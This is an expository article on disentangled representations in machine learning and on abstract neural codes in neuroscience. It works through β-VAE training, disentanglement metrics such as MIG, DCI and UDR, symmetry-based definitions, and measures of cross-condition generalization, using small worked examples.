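# Disentangled representations, the limits on identifying them, and abstraction in neural populations

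## Factors of variation, neurons and directions in a population

In machine learning, a disentangled representation is an internal description of data in which separate parts of a model carry separate underlying properties of the input. One unit of a network might follow the age of a face and another the direction of the light. Neuroscientists who study large groups of neurons use a similar idea, the abstract format. A variable is in an abstract format when a simple readout that learned it in some situations also reads it correctly in others. Researchers in each field sometimes borrow the other's term. Whether the two terms mean the same thing depends on whether a single neuron must carry each variable or a pattern across several neurons can.

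### Inputs and the factors behind them

A factor of variation, also called a latent factor or source, is an underlying quantity that differs from one input to another. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists pose, content, the location of objects and lighting as possible factors behind natural images. A greyscale photograph with a million pixels is a list of a million numbers, but a handful of factors may account for most of the differences between pictures.

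The brightness of any one pixel in an image depends on several factors at once. In the review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out that light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact in an image. A shadow, for example, can look like the edge of an object. They expect factors to vary largely independently of each other, with only a few changing at a time across successive real-world inputs. They also expect that what a learner finds out about one factor will mostly hold across many settings of the others. Neuroscientists use nearly the same idea in their notion of abstraction.

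Yoshua Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, admits that it is not obvious what counts as a factor. He suggests one criterion, that factors are things one could control separately, changing one and leaving the others alone. One can move a lamp without reshaping the chair it lights, so the lamp's position and the chair's shape are two factors. The criterion does not always give a unique list. For example, a person editing a picture can separately adjust red, green and blue, or hue, saturation and brightness, and both sets of controls describe the same colours.

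Separating factors is also different from ignoring them. An invariant feature stays the same when some factor changes. Features invariant to lighting help a program that only names objects, but they are useless for estimating the time of day from shadows. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer disentangling, which keeps the information about lighting in separate features. This is safer when nobody knows which tasks will come later.

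### Axes, directions and linear decoders

A representation, or code, is the vector of activities that a network layer or a neural population produces in response to an input. With two neurons, each input is a point on a plane, with the activity of neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and that of neuron 2 on the vertical axis. A hundred neurons require a hundred axes, but the arithmetic is the same. The responses of real neurons vary from trial to trial, so repeated presentations of one input produce a small cloud of points, and researchers often work with the cloud's centre.

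An axis is the activity of one neuron. A direction is a weighted sum of the activities of all the neurons, so each axis is a direction with a weight of 1 on one neuron and 0 on the others. Almost all directions put weight on more than one neuron, and moving along a direction usually changes the activity of many neurons together, in fixed proportions.

A linear decoder computes one such weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. With weights w₁, w₂, … and activities r₁, r₂, …, it outputs "yes" when w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … exceeds the threshold and "no" otherwise. On the graph paper, this amounts to drawing a straight line at right angles to the direction of the weights and checking which side a point falls on. With three neurons, the line becomes a plane.

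There are two reasons to rely on a linear decoder. First, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, a perspective article on how neurons combine variables, observe that a biological neuron is complex enough to perform linear decoding, so the decoder is a rough model of what one downstream cell could extract. Second, it separates information that is merely present from information in a convenient form. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of the concept of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, give the example of the retina. Its output contains the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process the signal further before a linear decoder can recover that identity. They also caution that a single neuron can perform nonlinear operations, and that a downstream neuron receives connections from only some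 of the cells upstream, so it may not have access to the particular combination it would need. Linear decoding results therefore depend partly on an assumption about what downstream neurons can extract.

### Three ways for a neuron to respond

The variables for a worked example come from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020). The team recorded 1,378 neurons from two monkeys, in the hippocampus and two areas of the frontal lobe. The monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to release a button or keep holding it. Two sets of rules fixed the correct action for each image and whether that action earned a reward, and the rules switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. In the trials the team analysed, nothing on the screen showed which set was in force, so the monkeys had to work it out from recent events.

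Let c stand for the context, meaning the set of rules in force, and v for the value, meaning whether a correct response brings a reward. Each is either +1 or −1, which gives four conditions. The average response of any neuron to these four conditions fits the formula

r = b + αc + βv + γcv,

where b is the neuron's baseline, α and β are the separate effects of context and value, and γ measures how far the effect of one variable depends on the other. The definitions follow from which of these numbers are zero:

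- Pure selectivity: the neuron responds to one variable only, so either α or β is non-zero and γ is zero.
- Linear mixed selectivity: the response is a weighted sum of both variables, so α and β are both non-zero and γ is zero.
- Nonlinear mixed selectivity: the response is not a sum of separate effects, so γ is non-zero.

Suppose a neuron has a baseline of 10 spikes per second, and context adds or subtracts 3 while value adds or subtracts 2. Its four rates are 15, 11, 9 and 5. Value changes the rate by 4 in either context, so the neuron has linear mixed selectivity. Another neuron fires at 20 spikes per second when c and v are both +1 and at 5 in every other condition. Value changes its rate by 15 in one context and not at all in the other, which no sum of separate effects can reproduce. Statisticians call this an interaction, and *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning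 to task and category* defines nonlinear mixed selectivity as an interaction of this kind. With noisy data, researchers test for it by regression. They fit the separate effects first, then check whether adding products such as cv predicts the neuron's firing significantly better.

How a neuron's selectivity is classified depends on which variables the researcher chose. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to praise, whether it comes in an email or aloud. A researcher who treats written and spoken praise as two variables will find linear mixed selectivity, while one who treats total praise as a single variable will find pure selectivity. Both descriptions are correct. Similarly, the product cv counts as an interaction between context and value, but a researcher who cared only about whether the two agree would treat it as a single variable.

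Pure selectivity is uncommon in most of the cortex. Tye and colleagues place it mainly where sensory signals enter and motor commands leave, and Bernardi and colleagues rarely found a neuron that responded to a single variable. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, report that neurons in sensory, decision-making and motor areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. The two codes that follow are idealisations because they leave out nonlinear mixing.

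### Codes A and B

In code A, neuron 1 equals c and neuron 2 equals v. Each neuron has pure selectivity, and the four conditions sit at the corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes. Code B is the same square rotated by 45 degrees. Neuron 1 equals (c − v)/√2 and neuron 2 equals (c + v)/√2, so both have linear mixed selectivity. The activities below are measured relative to a baseline, so they can be negative. Adding a constant to all of them would shift the square and change only the decoder's threshold.

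| Context c | Value v | Code A: neuron 1, neuron 2 | Code B: neuron 1, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1, +1 | 0, +1.41 |
| +1 | −1 | +1, −1 | +1.41, 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1, +1 | −1.41, 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |

In code A, an observer who recorded only neuron 1 could always identify the context but would learn nothing about value. In code B, no single neuron represents either variable. Neuron 1 is at baseline in two of the four conditions, and those two differ in both context and value. If the conditions are equally common, an observer who guesses whenever the neuron is at baseline can identify the context correctly in three trials out of four, and the same is true for value.

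A decoder that has both neurons loses nothing. In code A it reads context with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of zero. In code B it takes the sum of the two neurons and divides by √2:

(r₁ + r₂)/√2 = ((c − v) + (c + v))/2 = c.

To read out value, the decoder takes the difference, (r₂ − r₁)/√2, which equals v. Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so rotating the decoder's weights along with the points leaves every weighted sum unchanged. The decoder is also equally accurate if the noise is equally large in all directions. If one neuron is much noisier than the other, accuracy differs between the codes, because that neuron's noise affects the readout of only one variable in code A but of both in code B.

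Arithmetically, code B has pure selectivity for the sum and the difference of c and v, but these make poor factors because one cannot set them separately, as one can set context and value. Whenever the sum is +2 or −2, for example, the difference has to be zero. Tye and colleagues define mixed selectivity with respect to statistically independent variables, and the sum and difference are uncorrelated here but not independent.

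With either code, a linear decoder cannot determine whether c and v agree. Suppose both agreeing conditions lay above the threshold. In code A these are the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose weighted sums always add up to zero, so the threshold would have to be negative. Both disagreeing conditions would have to lie below it, and their weighted sums also add up to zero, so the threshold would have to be positive, which is a contradiction. The same argument holds if the square is rotated. Tye and colleagues describe a task of this kind, in which a mouse eats an unfamiliar fruit if it has smelled that fruit on another mouse's breath and avoids it if the smells do not match.

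Adding a third neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity, whose activity equals cv, removes the limit. The flat square becomes a tetrahedron, with the agreeing conditions above the plane of the square and the disagreeing ones below it, so a decoder can read agreement from the third neuron alone. Context and value can still be read with the old weights. A third neuron with linear mixed selectivity would only tilt the square, leaving it flat.

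### One word, two usages

Code B is where the vocabulary of the two fields parts. Bernardi and colleagues remark that representations of variables in an abstract format are typically low-dimensional, and that the machine-learning community often calls such representations "disentangled" or factorized. They go on to describe both the upright and the rotated square as having this geometry. In their usage a perfectly factorized code may consist of neurons with pure selectivity or with linear mixed selectivity, so code B is as disentangled as code A. (They do keep the word apart from "untangled", which vision scientists use for a code in which the brain has straightened out the curved and interwoven sets of responses to different objects.)

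Others use the word more narrowly. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, define disentanglement as "single neurons responding to single factors of variation". Formally, they write each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the factors and require that each neuron have at most one non-zero weight. Code A meets this requirement, but both neurons in code B violate it. Several neurons may share a factor, so a population with ten copies of each neuron in code A would still meet it. Research on the β-VAE, an image-compressing network whose training favours independent units, also concerns what each unit does.

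The ambiguity goes back at least to *Deep Learning of Representations*, where Bengio describes a disentangling representation as one from which a simple transformation, such as a linear one, can predict the factors. He adds that the transformation should ideally depend on only a few elements of the representation. Codes A and B both allow such a prediction, but the preference for few elements favours A. It does so slightly with two neurons and heavily with a thousand, where a random rotation would spread each factor over nearly all of them. More than a decade later, Baker and colleagues find that the literature still uses "disentanglement" for different things. Here, "disentangled" without further qualification has the narrow sense that each unit depends on at most one factor.

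A linear decoder that is free to weight every neuron gives the same result for codes A and B, so its success cannot show that any single neuron represents a single variable. In the monkeys' recordings, Bernardi and colleagues found context and value in an abstract format in all three brain areas before each new image appeared, even though few neurons were specialised for either variable.

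## Disentanglement as the β-VAE pursues and measures it

A linear decoder works equally well on codes A and B, so researchers who want one factor per unit need a training method that favours codes like A and a score that evaluates each unit separately. Bengio and colleagues had neither when they argued for disentangling in their review. They noted that a classifier has an obvious objective, which is to make fewer mistakes. They left open what a network should maximise to separate factors, though they expected it to learn from vast amounts of unlabelled data.

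Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, trace one early attempt to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1992 penalised a network when some of its units made another unit predictable. Such methods did not scale well, and most later methods needed labels or advance knowledge of the factors. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, obtained factor-like units from unlabelled pictures of faces and chairs by changing a single number in an existing kind of network. They use "disentangled" in the narrow sense.

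### From an image to latent units and back

The β-VAE is a version of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. The numbers are the activities of the latent units. One pass goes as follows:

1. The encoder receives an image, x, and outputs two numbers for each latent unit j, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ.
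2. The model draws the unit's activity at random around that mean: zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and a noise draw of −0.6, the activity is 0.7.
3. The decoder receives the list of activities, z, and outputs a prediction for every pixel. For black-and-white images, this is the probability that the pixel is white.

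Training adjusts both networks to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over the images:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the reconstruction term. p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, and E averages over the noise draws. If the decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to a white pixel being white, that pixel adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the total. If it assigns 0.1, the pixel adds −2.30.

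The second part is a penalty. The encoder's distribution for this image, q(z|x), is a normal distribution for each unit, with the means and standard deviations from step 1. The prior, p(z), is fixed, and under it every unit follows a standard normal distribution, independently of the other units and of the image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from the prior, and is zero when they are the same. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, and β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

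Both distributions treat the units as independent, so the divergence is a sum with one term per unit:

KLⱼ = ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

For the unit in step 2, this is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1) = 0.82 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | KL (nats) | Penalty at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
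| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 9.23 |

A unit avoids the penalty entirely only by outputting μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, which transmits only noise. To send the decoder any information, it has to vary its mean across images or reduce its noise, and both increase the penalty. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) therefore treat each unit as a noisy communication channel and the average KL as an upper limit on the information it carries per image. Suppose σ is always 0.5 and the means vary across images around zero with a variance of 0.75. The average KL is then ½(0.75 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1) = 0.69 nats, which is one bit. With β = 4, the penalty is 2.77 nats, so the unit is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

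### What a larger β does

Higgins and colleagues tested the effect on dSprites, as the dataset is now called, which has 737,280 synthetic images of a white heart, oval or square that varies in horizontal and vertical position, scale and rotation. With β = 4, one of the network's ten latent units followed horizontal position, another vertical position and another scale, while two shared rotation. The uninformative units had a KL divergence close to zero, so training had in effect switched them off. With β = 1, every unit but one mixed at least two factors.

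The penalty also makes reconstructions less detailed. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, trained networks on the same shapes and found that the reconstruction error per pixel rose from 0.0017 at β = 1 to 0.0113 at β = 60, where every generated shape looked like a hazy blob. Factors that change few pixels are the most likely to disappear. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a simple linear readout of whether the person had wavy hair was right 70.2% of the time at β = 1 and 63.7% at β = 8.

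Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement improves and then worsens as β rises, in an inverted U. If β is too high, the units together have less capacity than the factors need, and the network encodes several factors in the same units. The best β depends on the data and the network, and there is no formula for it. They used 5 for chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for CelebA. When they had no labels, they chose β by eye using latent traversals, in which they changed one unit's activity in steps, decoded each version and looked at what changed in the picture.

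### Why units specialise

It is not obvious why this should make each unit encode one factor. Rotating the prior leaves it unchanged, so matching it does not by itself favour code A over code B. Burgess and colleagues offer a hypothesis with several parts.

When the penalty forces the noisy distributions for different images to overlap, the decoder sometimes confuses one image with another. Confusing two similar images adds little error, so the network does best by giving similar images similar activities. In a test with a blurry spot that could appear anywhere on a black background, an ordinary VAE spread the spot's two coordinates over four units, and in places a tiny change in activity made the decoded spot jump. A network with β = 150 used two units, and the decoded spot moved smoothly as their activity changed.

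Smoothness alone would allow the two units to encode any rotation of the two coordinates. Burgess and colleagues think that units align with individual factors because some factors matter more for reconstruction than others. If a shape is a few pixels out of place, many pixels are wrong at once, so position needs a precise, low-noise channel. An error in scale affects the reconstruction less, so a noisier channel is enough. The encoder can only set noise separately for each unit, because its normal distribution has no correlations between units. If each unit mixed position and scale, neither factor could have the right amount of noise.

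For example, suppose that noise along one factor raises the reconstruction loss by 7.5 nats per unit of variance and noise along another raises it by 1.5, with β = 1 and the means held fixed. If each factor has its own unit, the best noise variances are 1/16 and 1/4, and the noise adds ½ ln 16 + ½ ln 4 = 2.08 nats to the loss, counting both the KL penalty and the worse reconstruction. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, reconstruction is equally sensitive to noise in both units, the best variance is 1/10 for each, and the noise adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats. The aligned code's loss is lower by 0.22 nats, or by 0.48 when β = 4. If reconstruction is equally sensitive to noise along both factors, the advantage is zero at any β.

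To test which factors a network encodes first, Burgess and colleagues gave one the true factors of the dSprites images, each with its own adjustable noise, and gradually raised the total information it could pass on from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats it used only the two position factors. It began using scale at about 6 nats, and its reconstructions showed the correct shape at 15.4 nats and the correct rotation at 23.8. This supports the claim that factors differ in value to the decoder. It is weaker evidence about how a network finds the factors, because this network was given them already separated.

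Position does not fit this account well. The horizontal and vertical factors always received equal shares of capacity, so a difference in value should not have fixed their axes. Yet Higgins and colleagues found units that followed the horizontal and vertical directions. They write that this alignment is not guaranteed, but that they saw it very often. Later theoretical work linked the unit-by-unit noise to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

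Burgess and colleagues also turned the experiment into a training method. They replaced the β term with −γ|KL − C|, where γ is a large constant and C is a target capacity that rises from 0 to 25 nats during training. The network can then encode the factors one after another, and by the end it has enough capacity to produce sharp images. On coloured dSprites, the method separated all the factors, and its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

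### Penalising dependence between the units

Other researchers traced the blur to the KL term. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) splits the term's average over the dataset into three parts: the information that the units carry about which image the network received, the total correlation, and a measure of how far each unit's overall distribution departs from the prior. Raising β increases the penalty on all three, including the information that the decoder needs.

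Total correlation measures how far a set of units is from being statistically independent:

TC = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … )

Here q(z) is the joint distribution of the units' activities over the whole dataset, and the right-hand side is what that distribution would be if each unit kept its own distribution of activity but were independent of the others. TC is zero only when the units are independent, as in code A. In code B, neuron 2 is at baseline whenever neuron 1 is not, and TC is 1 bit.

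Three methods target this dependence:

- FactorVAE, by Kim and Mnih, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. It estimates that quantity with an extra network that learns to distinguish real lists of activities from lists in which each unit's activities have been shuffled across images.
- β-TCVAE, by Chen and colleagues, has an equivalent objective. It applies β to the total correlation alone and estimates it from each batch of training images, without an extra network.
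- DIP-VAE, by Kumar and colleagues, penalises the covariances between units and pulls each unit's variance towards 1.

The covariance penalty is easier to compute than total correlation, but it can miss dependence between neurons. The two neurons in code B are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the DIP-VAE penalty is zero for code B, as it is for code A. Total correlation distinguishes the two codes only because context and value are binary. If both factors were normally distributed, the rotated neurons would be independent too. Kim and Mnih note that a low total correlation is necessary for disentangling but not sufficient, since a network whose units are all switched off also has a total correlation of zero.

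### Scores that use the true factors

When researchers generate the images themselves, they know the factors and can compare the model's units with them. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) divides disentanglement scores into those that require intervening on a factor and those that start from a table relating every unit to every factor.

The original β-VAE score is interventional. Higgins and colleagues generated pairs of images that shared one factor, such as scale, and differed at random in the others. They averaged the absolute differences between the two codes over many pairs and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the result. On the shapes dataset, the classifier was right 99.2% of the time for the β-VAE with β = 4 and 61.6% for the ordinary VAE. Kumar and colleagues, using their own classifier on the same dataset,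 obtained 80.7% for β = 4 and 81.3% for the ordinary VAE. They point out that the score depends on the classifier.

The metric can also give a perfect score to a flawed representation. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that ignored rotation and still scored 100%, because the classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination. Chen and colleagues object that the score does not measure whether units line up with factors. For example, if code A is rotated by 30 degrees instead of 45, both neurons mix value and context. But neuron 2 changes more than neuron 1 when context is held fixed, and neuron 1 changes more when value is held fixed, so the classifier can always name the fixed variable. Kim and Mnih's replacement metric, which looks for the unit that varies least, would also give this rotated code a perfect score.

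Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), which starts from a table. The mutual information between a unit and a factor, I(z; f), is the number of bits by which the unit's activity reduces the uncertainty about the factor. For K factors,

MIG = (1/K) × Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; fₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; fₖ)] / H(fₖ)

where z₍₁₎ is the unit that carries most information about factor fₖ, z₍₂₎ is the runner-up, and H(fₖ) is the factor's entropy, the total uncertainty about it. In code A, neuron 1 carries 1 bit about context and neuron 2 carries none. Context has an entropy of 1 bit, so the gap is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The same holds for value, and MIG is 1. In code B, neuron 1 is at baseline half the time and then reveals nothing about context. In the other half it settles the question, so it carries 0.5 bits. Neuron 2 also carries 0.5 bits, the gap is zero for both variables, and MIG is 0.

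Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which researchers abbreviate to DCI. They train one predictor per factor on the whole code and record how important each unit is to each prediction. With a linear predictor, the importance Rᵢₖ of unit i for factor k is the size of its weight. The disentanglement score of unit i is

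Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log Pᵢₖ, with Pᵢₖ = Rᵢₖ / (Rᵢ₁ + … + Rᵢ_K)

where the logarithm has base K. The sum is zero when the unit matters for one factor only and −1 when it matters equally for all of them. The overall score averages Dᵢ over units and gives more weight to the units that matter more. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction and asks whether each factor depends on one unit. Informativeness is the predictors' error.

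In code A, the weights are (1, 0) for context and (0, 1) for value. Each neuron helps predict only one variable, so the disentanglement score is 1. In code B, all four weights have an absolute value of 0.71, so Pᵢₖ is always ½, and each neuron scores 1 + ½(−1) + ½(−1) = 0. The prediction error is zero for both codes.

MIG and DCI agree on these two codes but can disagree on others. The table below adds a population with ten copies of each neuron in code A, and a pair in which one neuron is silent and the other fires at 10 + 3c + 2v, like the earlier neuron with linear mixed selectivity, whose rates were 15, 11, 9 and 5. All the codes are noise-free, and the DCI columns assume a linear predictor that divides its weight equally among identical neurons.

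| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten copies of each neuron in code A | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |
| One mixed neuron and one silent neuron | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |

MIG gives the tenfold population 0 because, for each variable, the second most informative neuron carries as much information as the first. Chen and colleagues intended this because they want compact codes, but every neuron in that population responds to only one variable. MIG gives the mixed neuron a perfect 1 because its four distinct rates identify both variables and no other neuron carries information about either. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their SAP score, which resembles MIG but measures how well each unit alone predicts a factor. The DCI disentanglement score comes closer to measuring whether each unit depends on at most one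 factor.

On real networks, the β-VAE's advantage over the ordinary VAE is less clear in DCI scores than it was in the β-VAE's own metric. Eastwood and Williams generated 200,000 images of a teapot that varied in viewing angle and colour. With one kind of predictor, disentanglement was 0.86 for the ordinary VAE and 0.90 for a β-VAE with β = 6; with a linear predictor, it was 0.67 and 0.66.

### Ranking models without labels

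For most datasets nobody knows the true factors, so none of these scores can be computed. This makes it hard to choose a network, because a large-scale comparison of these methods had shown that networks with the same settings and training data can differ widely if they start from different random weights. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which judges a network by how closely it resembles others trained with the same settings from different random weights. The method assumes that disentangled representations are all alike, while every entangled one is entangled in its own way, an idea adapted from the opening of *Anna Karenina*.

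The method trains many networks with the same settings but different starting weights, then compares them in pairs. For each pair, it measures how strongly every unit in one network matches every unit in the other, ignoring sign. It squares each unit's strongest match and divides by the sum of all that unit's matches. The pair's score is the average of these values over all units in both networks whose KL exceeds 0.01, which leaves out units that are switched off. A network's score is the median of its pair scores.

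Two runs might both learn code A, but with the neurons in a different order and one sign reversed. Each neuron then has one perfect match and no other, so the score is 1. If one run learns code A and the other learns code B, every match is 0.71, and each neuron contributes 0.5/1.41 = 0.35. Two runs that both learned code B would also score 1, so UDR works only if training does not keep producing the same mixture. Duan and colleagues justify this assumption with theoretical work on why VAEs disentangle, and caution that it may not hold for other kinds of model.

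They tested the method on 5,400 networks. On average, the rank correlation between UDR and four scores that use the true factors was 0.54, compared with 0.67 among those scores themselves. UDR sometimes matched visual inspection better than those scores did. For example, Kim and Mnih's score rated a β-TCVAE and a β-VAE almost equally, at 0.774 and 0.751, though the β-VAE's traversals were visibly cleaner. UDR gave them 0.444 and 0.607. Its main weakness is that it does not penalise a network for missing factors, and networks that learn only some of them often score higher. It also cannot recognise a single good network among bad ones. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) still uses UDR to choose training settings for a method for identifying concepts inside language models.

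### A definition based on symmetry

Scores that use the true factors must also assume that one list of factors is correct. Colour, for example, can be described by several equally good lists, and Duan and colleagues point out that a network loses points for learning a different one from the researchers'. Some factors do not fit on one unit. Bengio and colleagues had already expected that an object's position in space would need a group of numbers. Rotation is circular, so a single unit, which varies along a line, would have to jump somewhere on the circle. The β-VAE used two units for rotation, apparently as a sine and a cosine.

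Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, responded by defining disentanglement through transformations of the world, without reference to units. Their example is an object on a small grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change hue in steps around a colour circle. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. Each kind of change leaves the other properties alone, and each forms a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Write G₁, G₂ and G₃ for these groups and f(w) for the code that the network gives to a state of the world w. The code is disentangled if it meets two conditions:

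- Every transformation g of the world has a counterpart in the code, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w). Moving the object and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the counterpart of the move.
- The space of activities splits into subspaces Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, and the transformations in each group change only their own subspace.

A subspace may have any number of dimensions, and its axes need not be the activities of single units. A stricter version of the definition requires the counterparts to be linear, and *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) aims to measure how well a network meets it. When Higgins, Amos and colleagues trained a capacity-controlled β-VAE on the grid world, each of the three properties was represented by its own unit, and the network approximately satisfied the general definition. It did not satisfy the linear version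 or preserve the wrap-around at the edges.

The definition also explains why some factors cannot be separated. Turning an object by 90 degrees around one axis and then another gives a different result from turning it in the opposite order, so rotations about three axes do not form independent groups and must share one subspace. But the definition does not specify which groups to use. Horizontal and vertical movement can count as two groups or as a single group of all changes in position, and if they count as one, any rotation of the two position axes is acceptable. Some groups can also be divided in ways that mix position with colour. Higgins, Amos and colleagues assume that the world has a natural division and suggest that an agent could find it by acting and watching what stays the same.

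*Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) restates the definition with the same freedom over dimensions and axes. Code B satisfies it because switching the context moves the activity along only one diagonal of the plane, and switching the value moves it along only the other. But Code B scores zero on both MIG and DCI.

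## Abstraction as generalization of a linear readout across conditions

MIG and DCI assess units one at a time, whereas Bernardi and colleagues examine how a population's responses to different conditions are arranged relative to each other. They use cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score (PS) to measure how abstractly the population represents a variable. A third measure, shattering dimensionality (SD), captures how many other distinctions a linear decoder could draw from the same population.

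All three measures start from groupings of the experimental conditions. The monkeys' task had eight conditions, because context, value and the correct action each had two levels. There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four, and each split defines a yes-or-no variable that a decoder could try to read. Context, value and action are three of these variables, and most of the rest have no obvious name, but the team scored all 35.

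### Leaving out conditions instead of trials

The usual way to test whether a population encodes a variable is to train a decoder on some trials and test it on others. Bernardi and colleagues held out five trials from every condition, trained a linear decoder on the rest (at least ten per condition), tested it on the held-out trials, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. The training data included every condition, so a high score shows only that the decoder is robust to variation from trial to trial.

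CCGP requires a different split:

1. Choose a grouping, such as the four conditions of context 1 against the four of context 2.
2. Leave out one condition from each side and train a linear decoder on the other six.
3. Test the decoder on the two conditions left out.
4. Repeat this for all 4 × 4 = 16 ways of choosing the two conditions, and average the accuracies.

The results of the two tests differ most when neurons respond to each condition at random. With enough neurons, every condition produces a distinctive pattern, and a decoder can learn which four patterns belong to context 1, but this does not help it classify a pattern it has not seen. Ordinary decoding is then excellent, while CCGP is at chance (0.5).

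Random arrangements of conditions are also the baseline for deciding whether a variable is abstract. The team moved the cloud of responses for each condition to a random position, keeping the overall spread of the conditions and the general shape of the noise, and recomputed CCGP many times. A variable counts as abstract if its real CCGP is significantly above this range. Shuffling the condition labels across trials would be a weaker test, because it destroys nearly all the information in the data, so a variable could pass without being abstract. A random arrangement usually leaves the variables decodable in the ordinary way.

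### Parallel directions and separable groupings

The parallelism score (PS) does not require a decoder. For two conditions on opposite sides of a grouping, the vector from the population's average response in one to its average response in the other is a coding direction for the variable. If switching the context always changes the activity in the same way, whatever the value and action, the coding directions for context are parallel.

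Eight conditions give four arrows and six angles between them, and the score is the average cosine of those angles. The experimenter does not know in advance how to pair the conditions on the two sides, so Bernardi and colleagues tried all 24 pairings and kept the highest average. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies the same 16 splits and 24 pairings to features taken from language models.

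Shattering dimensionality (SD) is the accuracy of ordinary decoding averaged over all balanced groupings. If SD is high, a linear readout can produce many different responses to the same set of conditions.

### A square, a tetrahedron and a distorted square

With only context and value, there are four conditions and three balanced groupings: by context, by value, and by whether the two agree (exclusive-or). Each side of a grouping has two conditions, so the decoder trains on one from each side and is tested on the other two.

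In code A, neuron 1 equals c and neuron 2 equals v. Suppose we train the decoder to classify context using the two rewarded conditions, (1, 1) and (−1, 1). These differ only in neuron 1, so the decoder puts all its weight on that neuron and also classifies both unrewarded conditions correctly. Both arrows for context are (2, 0), so PS is 1. Agreement is not linearly separable, and if a decoder performs at chance on it, SD is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.83.

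Averaged over all four training choices, though, CCGP is only 0.75. Two of the choices pair conditions that differ in both variables, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Training on such a pair does not determine whether the decoder should learn context or value, so it weights both neurons equally, and the two test conditions fall exactly on its threshold. This happens because there are so few conditions. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube, all 16 splits give perfect generalization.

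CCGP for agreement in code A is 0. A decoder trained on (1, 1) and (1, −1) classifies positive activity in neuron 2 as agreement, which is wrong in both of the other conditions. A score far below 0.5 therefore shows that the coding direction reverses between conditions.

Code C has four neurons, one per condition. Each neuron's activity is 2 in its own condition and 0 in the others. In the notation used earlier, the neuron for c = v = +1 follows r = 0.5 + 0.5c + 0.5v + 0.5cv, so it has nonlinear mixed selectivity. A decoder can read any grouping by giving positive weights to the two neurons on one side and negative weights to the two on the other, so SD is 1. But a decoder trained to read context from the rewarded conditions gives weight only to the two neurons active in them. Both are silent in the unrewarded conditions, so the decoder performs at chance there and CCGP is 0.5. The arrows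 for context involve different neurons in the rewarded and unrewarded conditions, so they are at right angles and PS is 0.

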